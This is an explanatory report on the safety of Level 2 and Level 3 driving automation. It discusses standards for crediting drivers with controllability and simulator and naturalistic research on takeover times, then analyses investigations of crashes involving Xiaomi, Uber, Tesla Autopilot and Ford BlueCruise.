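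ISO 21448 also takes drivers into account. One way to justify an acceptance limit is to compare an unwanted steering correction with a gust of side wind, which drivers already handle. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as inattention while using a Level 2 system. Switching on a motorway feature in a city is what ISO calls direct misuse, because it may cause an error such as not reacting to a stop sign. Falling asleep is indirect misuse, because it doesn't cause the car's error but leaves the driver unable to correct it.

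ISO works through a case in which a Level 2 car has a camera to detect inattention. For someone to come to harm, the car must choose a wrong path, the driver must be inattentive, and the camera must fail to notice. With invented numbers, suppose the car chooses a dangerous path once every 10,000 hours, drivers are inattentive 10% of the time, and the camera misses 20% of that inattention. If the three are independent, the rate of uncorrected errors is

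$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 0.1\times 0.2=\frac{1}{500{,}000}\ \text{per hour}$$

The wrong paths and the monitoring camera's failures may well not be independent. Low sun can dazzle the road camera and also lead the driver to put on sunglasses, which can block the monitoring camera's view of the driver's eyes. If every wrong path occurred in such conditions and the monitoring camera never worked in them, the rate would be one per 100,000 hours, five times higher.

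ISO 21448 excludes feature abuse, its term for deliberate acts that clearly violate a system's intended use. Hanging a weight on the steering wheel to fool the hands-on sensor would probably count. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman argues that manufacturers should also guard against foreseeable abuse, especially once it becomes widespread. His view makes sense for a product sold to the public, because the people in other cars have no say in how the driver uses it.

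### Requirements for training data

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), a specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs of an AI component, by systematic errors or by random hardware errors. Developers derive safety requirements for the component, choose an architecture that limits the effects of its errors, test it, and assemble the evidence into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL Solutions, which sells consulting on the specification, says the document also covers measures after deployment.

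The data need their own requirements. In a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) follow a dataset from collection through annotation and curation to maintenance, and look for hazards that its shortcomings could cause.

A team training a network to recognise police cars stopped in a motorway lane at night might start by requiring several thousand examples with different liveries, lights and weather at the collection stage. During annotation, it would check how often people had labelled a stationary car as moving. During curation, it would make sure that frames from the same incident did not appear in both the training and the test data, since the network could otherwise pass the test by recognising a scene it had already seen. During maintenance, it would add new examples when a police force changed its lights.

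The developer chooses these numbers and checks. ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through the specification's steps for a learned object detector to show how they fit together. Even a thorough dataset does not settle how many missed objects are acceptable. A team that expects the driver to compensate for them can justify a weaker requirement for the detector, much as a C1 rating lowers an integrity level.

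### UL 4600 and the missing supervisor

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision and that nobody will intervene in the driving (UL, 2023). A safety argument under the standard therefore cannot count on a driver during normal driving, although people can still contribute to safety in other ways, such as maintenance. So the standard provides no ready-made argument for the safety of a supervised Level 2 car.

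Companies that use UL 4600 build a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the standard does not require any particular technology, and design teams can expand the safety case to cover their own concerns.

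A company could use this method for a Level 2 car. It might claim that drivers correct wrong steering before the car leaves its lane. To support the claim, it would need to show how often drivers are watching when the steering goes wrong, how often the monitoring camera misses those who aren't, and that the car leaves drivers enough time to react. Showing that there is enough time is difficult if, as with openpilot, the steering limit lets the car move a metre sideways in 0.9 seconds. The tests should include people who have used the system for months, whose habits will differ from those of first-time users. If crash reports later contradict the claim, the company has to change the car or withdraw the claim.

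### The dispute over crediting the driver

Counting on the driver is reasonable for the faults that ISO 26262 mainly addresses. If the power steering fails while someone is driving by hand, the driver is already watching the road and holding the wheel, and may never experience the fault again. Twenty drivers on a test track are therefore a fair, though small, sample of drivers on the road. Engineers can also consult worked examples, such as those in SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018), which covers systems that control a car's motion.

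The credit is harder to justify when correcting the car becomes routine. If a steering fault occurs once in ten million hours and drivers correct it 99% of the time, there is one crash per billion hours. If a network makes an equally dangerous misjudgement every 100 hours, the same drivers will have a crash every 10,000 hours. C1 describes the drivers accurately in both cases, but it doesn't measure how often they have to act. ISO 21448 partly addresses this problem because a company that sets a limit on crashes per hour has to count both the errors and the drivers' failures to correct them.

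Even then, the company needs to know how well people will correct the errors, and Koopman applies Bainbridge's ironies to this question. In his hypothetical example, the driver of a car that stops at only half of all stop signs will stay ready to brake, but after 999 correct stops in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when the car misses the thousandth sign. One step in the analysis is therefore circular, because controllability depends on how reliable the finished system is, but engineers assign the rating before the system exists. A software update could move a hazard from C1 to C3 by making the car more reliable, and a half-hour test with first-time users might not detect the change.

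Defenders of ISO 26262 can reply that the standard doesn't require anyone to assume an attentive driver. Becker and colleagues analysed a disengaged one, chose C3, and got level D. On this view, the ratings are too optimistic but the method works. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* makes the related point that, in recent accidents, failures usually attributed to human error may stem from wrong design assumptions.

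Besides a stricter rating, Koopman, who helped write UL 4600, wants cars to help drivers stay attentive, and to slow down and eventually stop if drivers don't respond. He accepts that drivers can manage clear limitations, such as a system that never responds to traffic lights. But he considers sudden swerves and other surprises that an ordinary person can't correct to be design defects, whatever the manual says about the driver's responsibility. In Europe, UN Regulation 171 sets requirements for supervised systems.

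The remaining disagreement is over how much credit manufacturers can claim for driver monitoring. Wiggerich notes that current systems can check whether a driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road, but not whether the driver has understood the situation. A manufacturer that claims C1 because its camera keeps drivers looking ahead is therefore assuming an understanding that the camera doesn't measure.

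Some engineers object that removing the driver makes the ratings too strict. *Controllability and Driving Automation*, a 2025 SAE paper, points out that a component with no role in the automation can face tougher requirements once nobody can intervene, even though the component and its possible failures haven't changed. This raises costs and makes existing parts harder to reuse. But the examples from Koopman, Kane and Black suggest that if the brakes were acceptable partly because a person could press harder, something else now has to do that.

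In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose extending controllability at Levels 4 and 5 with two measures. Predictability describes how well other road users can anticipate the car. Transferability describes how reliably the car can hand over to its own fallback system before a fault causes harm, in classes from T0 (best) to T3 (no usable fallback). They also compare the class claimed for the design with the class that tests support in a given situation. For a car designed to pull onto the hard shoulder, a company might claim T1, but the car might achieve only T3 where parked vehicles block the shoulder. That gap of two classes makes the claim invalid there unless the company changes the design or keeps the car off such roads.

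Their proposal does not change Level 2, but the same comparison would also work for a human supervisor. A company could compare the controllability class it assumed during design with the class that experienced owners achieve on the road, and do so again after each major update.

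## How quickly and how well drivers take over

Whether a hazard is rated C1 or C3 depends on what drivers do in the first few seconds after something goes wrong. Researchers have measured these responses mostly in driving simulators, where every participant can face the same obstacle without risk of injury.

### Takeover times in simulators

The usual measure is takeover time, which runs from the takeover request, or from when the hazard appears if there is no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. In that time, the driver has to notice the request or hazard, work out what is happening, choose a response, and move hands and feet back to the controls.

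In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) gathered 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car. The 129 studies supplied 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. To find out what caused the variation, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

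| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available, compared with shorter | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
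| Request with sound, compared with a visual one only (few studies) | −1.41 s |

In the first row, drivers with more time took longer to take over. An earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds available and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. A driver three seconds from a crashed car brakes at once, but one with half a minute may finish reading a sentence first. Takeover time therefore depends on both how fast people can respond and how fast they think they need to, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates the two.

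A driver can take over quickly but badly. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, notes that drivers with more time generally take over more slowly but perform better. Someone who grabs the wheel after one second may not yet have checked whether the next lane is free.

The effect of practice suggests that the simulator results overstate how well ordinary drivers take over. Participants were one second faster the second time, and they knew they were in an experiment about automation. An owner may drive for months before the system makes its first dangerous error, which is the situation that worried Bainbridge.

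### The slowest drivers

Suppose a carmaker gives drivers seven seconds to respond. In one test, ten drivers each take four seconds. In another, nine take three seconds and one takes thirteen. The average is four seconds in both tests, but in the second, one driver in ten is too late.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how much take-over times vary when nothing is urgent. Twenty-six people sat in a simulated car on a motorway at 70 miles per hour, either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. A car at that speed covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The newspaper readers were slower on average, and their times varied more.

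Those drivers had no reason to hurry, so the longest times show how long a car may have to keep driving after an ordinary request, for instance before a motorway exit, rather than how the drivers would have reacted to a crash ahead. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton wants designers to accommodate the full range of takeover times instead of the mean or median. Eriksson adds that if designers borrow a short limit from emergency studies, such as seven seconds, drivers may swerve or brake harshly when there is no emergency.

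Even this range may be too narrow. The participants were all between 20 and 52 years old, and they knew another request was coming because one arrived every 30 to 45 seconds. A sample of 26 people will also rarely include a driver as slow as the slowest in a thousand, but a carmaker that sells a million cars will have such drivers among its customers.

Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, rise together, with a correlation of 0.82. Holding a phone therefore probably delays the slowest drivers by more than the average delay of 1.33 seconds. The meta-analysis can't show how much more, because it contains group averages. Martens and Zhang (*Transition from automated to manual driving*, 2020) point out that individual times could have been much longer than these averages and that collisions come from the outliers.

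### The ten-second rule in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorway-type roads and correspond to Level 3. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, and the amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), raised the limit to 130.

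When the system needs the driver to take over, it must issue a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and it must keep driving while it waits. It must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows to a standstill with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre may not begin until at least ten seconds after the request, and the car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

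At 130 kilometres per hour, the car travels 361 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at the normal maximum takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The driver can take over at any point before the car stops. A driver who needs twelve seconds will find the car already slowing. By the time someone as slow as the slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took over, it would have stopped, possibly in a motorway lane.

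Ten seconds is well above the mean of 2.72. According to one review that Zhang and colleagues summarise, anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, ten is adequate. The rule doesn't guarantee ten seconds in every case. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately. For unexpected roadworks, it only has to issue the request once it detects them. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

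The regulation also requires the car to check for at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it requests a takeover. When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request, the system hands over control only if it confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from a gaze towards the road or the mirrors.

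Those checks can't establish that the driver has understood the scene. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) imagines a car that, as it approaches roadworks, asks its driver to look up from a film. The driver glances at the road and says "I'm ready", but may have understood the scene or may just be doing what the car asked. Feng treats looking, understanding and being able to control the car as separate abilities that return at different speeds, so the first touch of the wheel or pedal is only partial evidence that the driver is ready.

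The United Nations (2026) received the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems on 28 July 2026. The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of being notified. That period had not ended by 4 December.

### Takeovers on real roads

A Level 2 car often gives no takeover request, so researchers have no obvious starting point for measuring takeover time. Wang and Zhou (2026) used the logged disengagement as their reference point in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 clips from 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each clip runs from ten seconds before a disengagement to ten seconds after it.

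The clips come from equipment based on openpilot. The researchers operated some of it around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers operated the rest elsewhere. In about two-thirds of the clips, the car's factory system was driving and the equipment only recorded. The results therefore cover driver assistance from many manufacturers, as used by people keen enough to install such a device or share its recordings.

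Most disengagements had ordinary causes. In 4,192 clips the driver was turning, in 3,090 stopping for a traffic light or sign, and in 2,581 changing lanes. The researchers excluded these and the clips they couldn't classify, and kept 6,206 in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. Sorting the clips took judgement, and when the team relabelled 325 of them without seeing the first labels, the new labels matched the originals 79% of the time.

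In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake commonly switches the system off, so the order of events partly reflects the car's design rather than the driver's foresight.

### Danger after the takeover

Wang and Zhou's main safety measure is time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed. With a gap *s* and a closing speed *c*, it is

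$$\text{TTC}=\frac{s}{c}$$

If a car travelling at 25 metres per second is 30 metres behind one travelling at 15, the gap closes at 10 metres per second and the time-to-collision is 3 seconds.

In 78.5% of the 2,031 events in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In events with braking, the average curve reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou estimate that the conflict ended within five seconds in about three-quarters of the 2,031 events.

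It would be wrong to conclude that the takeovers made things worse. In the example, suppose the driver brakes at a steady 2 metres per second squared while the car ahead holds its speed. After five seconds the gap stops closing with 5 metres to spare, so there is no collision. Yet the time-to-collision first falls from 3 seconds to 2.2, because the gap shrinks faster than the closing speed does. For it to rise from the start, the driver would have to brake harder than

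$$\frac{c^2}{s}=\frac{10^2}{30}\approx 3.3\ \text{m/s}^2$$

Most of the takeovers weren't emergencies. Across all those with a valid measurement, the median minimum time-to-collision was 12.8 seconds before disengagement and 8.7 seconds after it. Some decline is normal when a driver intervenes during an approach and the braking takes time to build up. Wang and Zhou don't know what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

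If engineers judge a takeover only by the time to the first press of the brake, they count a driver who reacts promptly but brakes too gently as a success. The car may still be getting closer to danger at that moment, and the outcome depends on what the driver does in the next second or two.

The researchers also reviewed a smaller, more alarming group of 749 clips, which showed takeovers with thin margins, violent movements or strong driver responses. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. After 40% of those 323 takeovers, the time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds, and in 17% the car braked at more than 5 metres per second squared, the threshold for an emergency manoeuvre under Regulation 157.

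In 97 of the 323 cases, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the recorded data, appeared there late, or didn't match the data. It isn't possible to tell from the recordings which component was at fault, or whether the factory system had the same wrong information. In one published example, the factory system barely slowed for most of the approach, and the driver then braked sharply. Two standard car-following models, given the same data, would have started braking earlier.

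### When drivers decide to step in

Wang and Zhou also looked for what prompts a takeover. They took 822 cases in which the driver went on following the same vehicle and fitted a formula to the braking. Apart from a delay of about a third of a second, it is

$$\text{braking}=3.21\,v^{0.74}\,s^{-0.22}\,\frac{c}{s}$$

where *v* is the car's own speed. At 25 metres per second with a closing speed of 10, the formula gives braking of about 2.4 metres per second squared at a distance of 60 metres and 5.5 at 30 metres.

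They then applied this formula for human-like braking to each second of the approaches before takeovers. Drivers were more likely to disengage the system when the car was closing faster than the formula allowed. For each extra 0.01 per second in *c*/*s*, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher.

This fits the intuition that people step in when the car brakes later than they would. But adding the measure to speed, distance and closing rate improved the accuracy of predictions only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

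### The takeovers that never happened

Every clip in ADAS-TO is centred on a disengagement. If 95 drivers took over in 100 dangerous approaches and five did nothing while the system stayed on, the dataset would contain the 95 and could omit all five. Researchers therefore can't use it to calculate the share of errors that humans catch, which the safety of a supervised car depends on. They also can't calculate takeovers per mile, because the dataset leaves out the hours of driving between clips. The released clips also have no footage from a camera facing the driver.

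Earlier work on real roads also focused on takeovers but involved far fewer drivers. Much of it used MIT-AVT, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that recorded 122 people over 511,000 miles, according to Wang and Zhou. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) describes one analysis of 739 takeovers by 16 drivers of Teslas and Cadillacs, and another of 428 disengagements by 14 Cadillac drivers.

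MIT-AVT also has cameras inside the car. Alberto Morando and colleagues used the footage in 2021 to study where drivers looked before and after switching off Tesla's Autopilot on 290 occasions. The drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards, when they were driving by hand.

A study published in 2020 by MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tracked how the attention of 20 volunteers changed over a month of driving. Ten drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, and the rest drove another car. At first, the Volvo drivers behaved much as they did when driving by hand. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

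Warnings change drivers' behaviour, though not always in the intended way. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Over the weeks they responded faster, so fewer warnings escalated. That could mean they were paying more attention, or that they had learned how long they could look away before they had to touch the wheel.

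These samples are tiny, and people who know they are on camera may behave better than usual. The studies also did not measure whether an inattentive driver would have missed a real hazard. But they give direct evidence that the habits drivers form over weeks differ from those of the first day.

### Two to four seconds in Anhui

On the night of 29 March 2025, an SU7, an electric car made by the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province. Roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic to the other carriageway. All three people in the car died. On 1 April, Xiaomi published a timeline based on the car's data.

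| Time | Event according to Xiaomi |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver assistance is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Warning about mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning about an obstacle ahead; the system starts to slow the car |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
| 22:44:26 | Steering almost straight, brake pedal at 38% |
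| 22:44:26–28 | Impact |

The driver took over quickly by the standards of the simulator studies, acting about one second after the warning, compared with an average of 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. But the impact came two to four seconds after the warning. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared from 116 kilometres per hour needs four seconds and 65 metres to stop, even if the brakes work fully at once. If braking starts one second late, the car needs 97 metres.

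The driver also braked only partly. Xiaomi put the last confirmed speed before impact at about 97 kilometres per hour. At that speed, the car still had 70% of its original kinetic energy. Harder braking would have slowed the car more, but the whole-second timestamps are too coarse to show whether it could have stopped. They also don't show whether the driver was watching the road before the warning. The previous attention warning had come more than seven minutes earlier.

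Since this was a Level 2 system, the driver was responsible for noticing the roadworks unaided. The system had disengaged a few seconds before impact, so the driver was also formally in control when the car crashed. A count of only those crashes that happened with the system still on would have left this one out.

The crash increased pressure on Chinese regulators to set binding rules. In September 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", China's term for Level 2 systems. The draft would require cars to check both the driver's hands and gaze from 1 January 2027. A gaze check might have brought an inattentive driver's eyes back to the road sooner, but it would not have made the SU7 detect the barrier any earlier.

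## Crashes in which the supervisor did not take over in time: Uber, Autopilot, BlueCruise and FSD

Recordings centred on disengagements leave out the drivers who never took over. Crash investigations cover some of those drivers. In the United States, two agencies do most of these investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs individual crashes, names a probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. NHTSA looks for defects across whole model ranges and can force a recall. Because both agencies start from crashes, their files don't show what share of errors drivers catch. But they can show how a driver came to miss one, sometimes with events timed to a fraction of a second.

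### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. One safety driver was supervising the car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system. The NTSB had Uber's data logs and video from a camera facing the driver, so it could compare what the system and the driver were doing.

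| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; classified as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, expected to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
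| 2.6 | Bicycle, assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, expected to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking held back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | |
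| 0.02 | Switches off | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The safety driver pressed the brake 0.7 seconds later.

The system tracked Herzberg for 5.6 seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian. It used an object's class and previous positions to predict where the object would go. Herzberg's successive positions would have shown her walking steadily towards the car's path, but each time the system changed her class, it discarded those positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

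### Rules that relied on the safety driver

Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or an abrupt change in braking. When the software detected one, it delayed braking for a second so that it could check for a false alarm and the safety driver could take over, but it didn't alert her during that second. If the danger remained, the software braked hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

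Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. By the time the software recognised the emergency, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and a separate rule stopped the car from braking hard just to reduce the force of the impact. That rule mattered because pedestrians are much more likely to survive a slower impact. The car was then roughly 22 metres away and travelling at 19 metres per second. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 18 miles per hour instead of 39. Uber's limit on abrupt changes in braking would have made the benefit smaller.

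The NTSB report doesn't explain how Uber built the classifier, and a trained network may well have produced the changing labels. But discarding an object's past positions, delaying the brakes and not braking hard when that would only make a crash less severe were explicit design decisions. A reviewer could have read these rules and asked what would happen if the safety driver was looking elsewhere. The crash shows that software can be unsafe even when people can inspect its rules.

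The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber's system switched it off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and there was no way to prioritise conflicting commands to the brakes. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate how well the Volvo system would have performed. A British research centre's test with a dummy and a bicycle supported the general result.

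The safety driver was the remaining safeguard, but she had a television programme streaming on her phone throughout the trip and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time.

Earlier in the Tempe trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the supervisor that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash, it did not warn her until 0.2 seconds before impact. She was also used to trips on which nothing went wrong, having completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

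About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, after a new tablet made it easier to record events. Uber's cameras could have revealed phone use, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the video. The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

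Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, live monitoring of the driver's attention and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Its software now kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and could brake to soften a collision. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is plausible, but Uber was testing the software on the crash that had prompted the changes, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle other dangerous situations.

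### Autopilot and hazards in plain view

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier incidents. The investigation concerned customers using a product that had been on sale for years, unlike the Tempe crash, which involved an employee in a prototype.

*Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes NHTSA's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. Investigators examined 446 in detail, using video, vehicle logs and other data. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions, though they had video and logs for some.

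| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for instance on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Car was using a test version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
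| Excluded: indeterminate | 131 | 4 |

NHTSA excluded 377 of the 956 crashes, including more than half of the 29 fatal ones, so the total is not a count of crashes caused by Autopilot. The agency based its case against Autopilot mainly on the 211 frontal crashes, which killed 14 people and injured 49.

For 109 of these, investigators could estimate how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, for five to ten seconds in 40, for two to five seconds in 42 and for less than two seconds in 8. An attentive driver would therefore have had at least five seconds in more than half of the crashes, well above the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in the simulator studies, although participants in those studies were usually responding to a signal.

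NHTSA had data on the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and in 78% the driver either didn't steer or steered less than a second before it.

The drivers had nevertheless satisfied Autopilot's attention checks. At that time, the system judged engagement mainly by force on the steering wheel, but a hand resting on the wheel is weak evidence that a driver is watching the road. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* described an earlier stage of the investigation, in which NHTSA examined 11 crashes where the driver took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. According to the records, all 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel. Nine of the cars had given no attention alert until the last minute before impact, and four had given none at all.

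Some crashes happened after the driver intervened. Autopilot combined automatic steering with cruise control, and turning the wheel hard enough switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on. A driver who switched it off without realising could be travelling at motorway speed with nobody steering. NHTSA studied 55 such crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the override. A count of successful takeovers could easily include these crashes, because the driver had moved the wheel and the automatic steering had disengaged.

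NHTSA compared Autopilot with Level 2 systems from other manufacturers and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Drivers could use Autopilot in many situations, but it did little to keep them engaged. Several rival systems let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed their assistance. Autopilot resisted these adjustments and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

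NHTSA found a pattern of crashes that attentive drivers could have avoided and a design that did too little to keep drivers attentive. Its analysis doesn't show that using Autopilot made a crash more likely per mile. People also hit stationary vehicles when driving without Autopilot, and the agency avoided a simple comparison of crash rates because the data were too patchy. The crashes Tesla learns of automatically are mostly ones in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

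### The recall and the doubts about it

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering all its models with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars in the United States. Tesla acknowledged in the filing that Autopilot's controls might not be enough in some circumstances for a system that needs constant supervision. The company agreed to the recall without accepting NHTSA's analysis. To fix the problem, it issued a software update with more prominent warnings and additional checks on drivers.

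NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. In its closing summary, the agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agency also announced a new investigation into whether the recall had worked. Crashes had continued after the update, and owners had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and could easily reverse it.

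Such a remedy is harder to evaluate than a replaced brake hose. The update may make drivers spend more time looking ahead without helping them recognise a stationary fire engine sooner. Crashes could also fall because automatic braking improved. NHTSA would need to know how many crashes were reported, how drivers' attention changed, and how often hazards arose while Autopilot was on.

### BlueCruise and the camera on the driver

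Ford's BlueCruise had two safeguards that the NTSB had urged on other carmakers. A camera tracked where the driver was looking, and Ford allowed hands-free driving only on motorways and similar roads that it had approved in advance. Even so, the system was involved in two fatal crashes in early 2024, which the NTSB described in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (31 March 2026).

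In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 miles per hour hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E travelling at about 72 miles per hour in a 45-mile-per-hour work zone hit two stationary cars, killing both of their drivers. Both crashes happened at night. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered away. In each case, a driver ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstruction moments before, although the driver in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier.

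A written rule helps explain why the cars didn't slow. Above 65 miles per hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores any vehicle that its sensors haven't detected moving. Ford chose this rule because the system can misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stationary car, and braking suddenly could cause a rear-end crash. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but it didn't mention the rule. A driver who had watched the car slow smoothly for moving traffic had no obvious reason to expect it to ignore a stationary car.

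Both cars had a separate emergency braking system, which was switched on but never requested braking. To do so, it needed high confidence from the camera and radar together. Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect systems of that generation to react reliably at high speed in the dark to a stationary vehicle.

The driver-monitoring camera began warning the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away, but even a brief glance at the road restarted the count. In San Antonio, the driver was alternating between the road and the car's central screen, probably to follow directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, the car covered about 167 metres and he looked ahead three times, for a total of no more than 0.4 seconds. Because these glances restarted the count, the system still classified him as attentive and gave no warning.

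The NTSB found that alcohol had impaired the driver in the Philadelphia crash, that cannabis may have worsened the impairment, and that the driver was probably using a phone. Ford's camera was designed to detect distraction, not intoxication, and it couldn't always tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a nearby object. Speed added to the danger, because a car at 72 miles per hour needs about two and a half times as much distance to stop as one at 45. Ford let drivers set its speed-limiting cruise control up to 20 miles per hour above the speed limit, or use BlueCruise without that feature.

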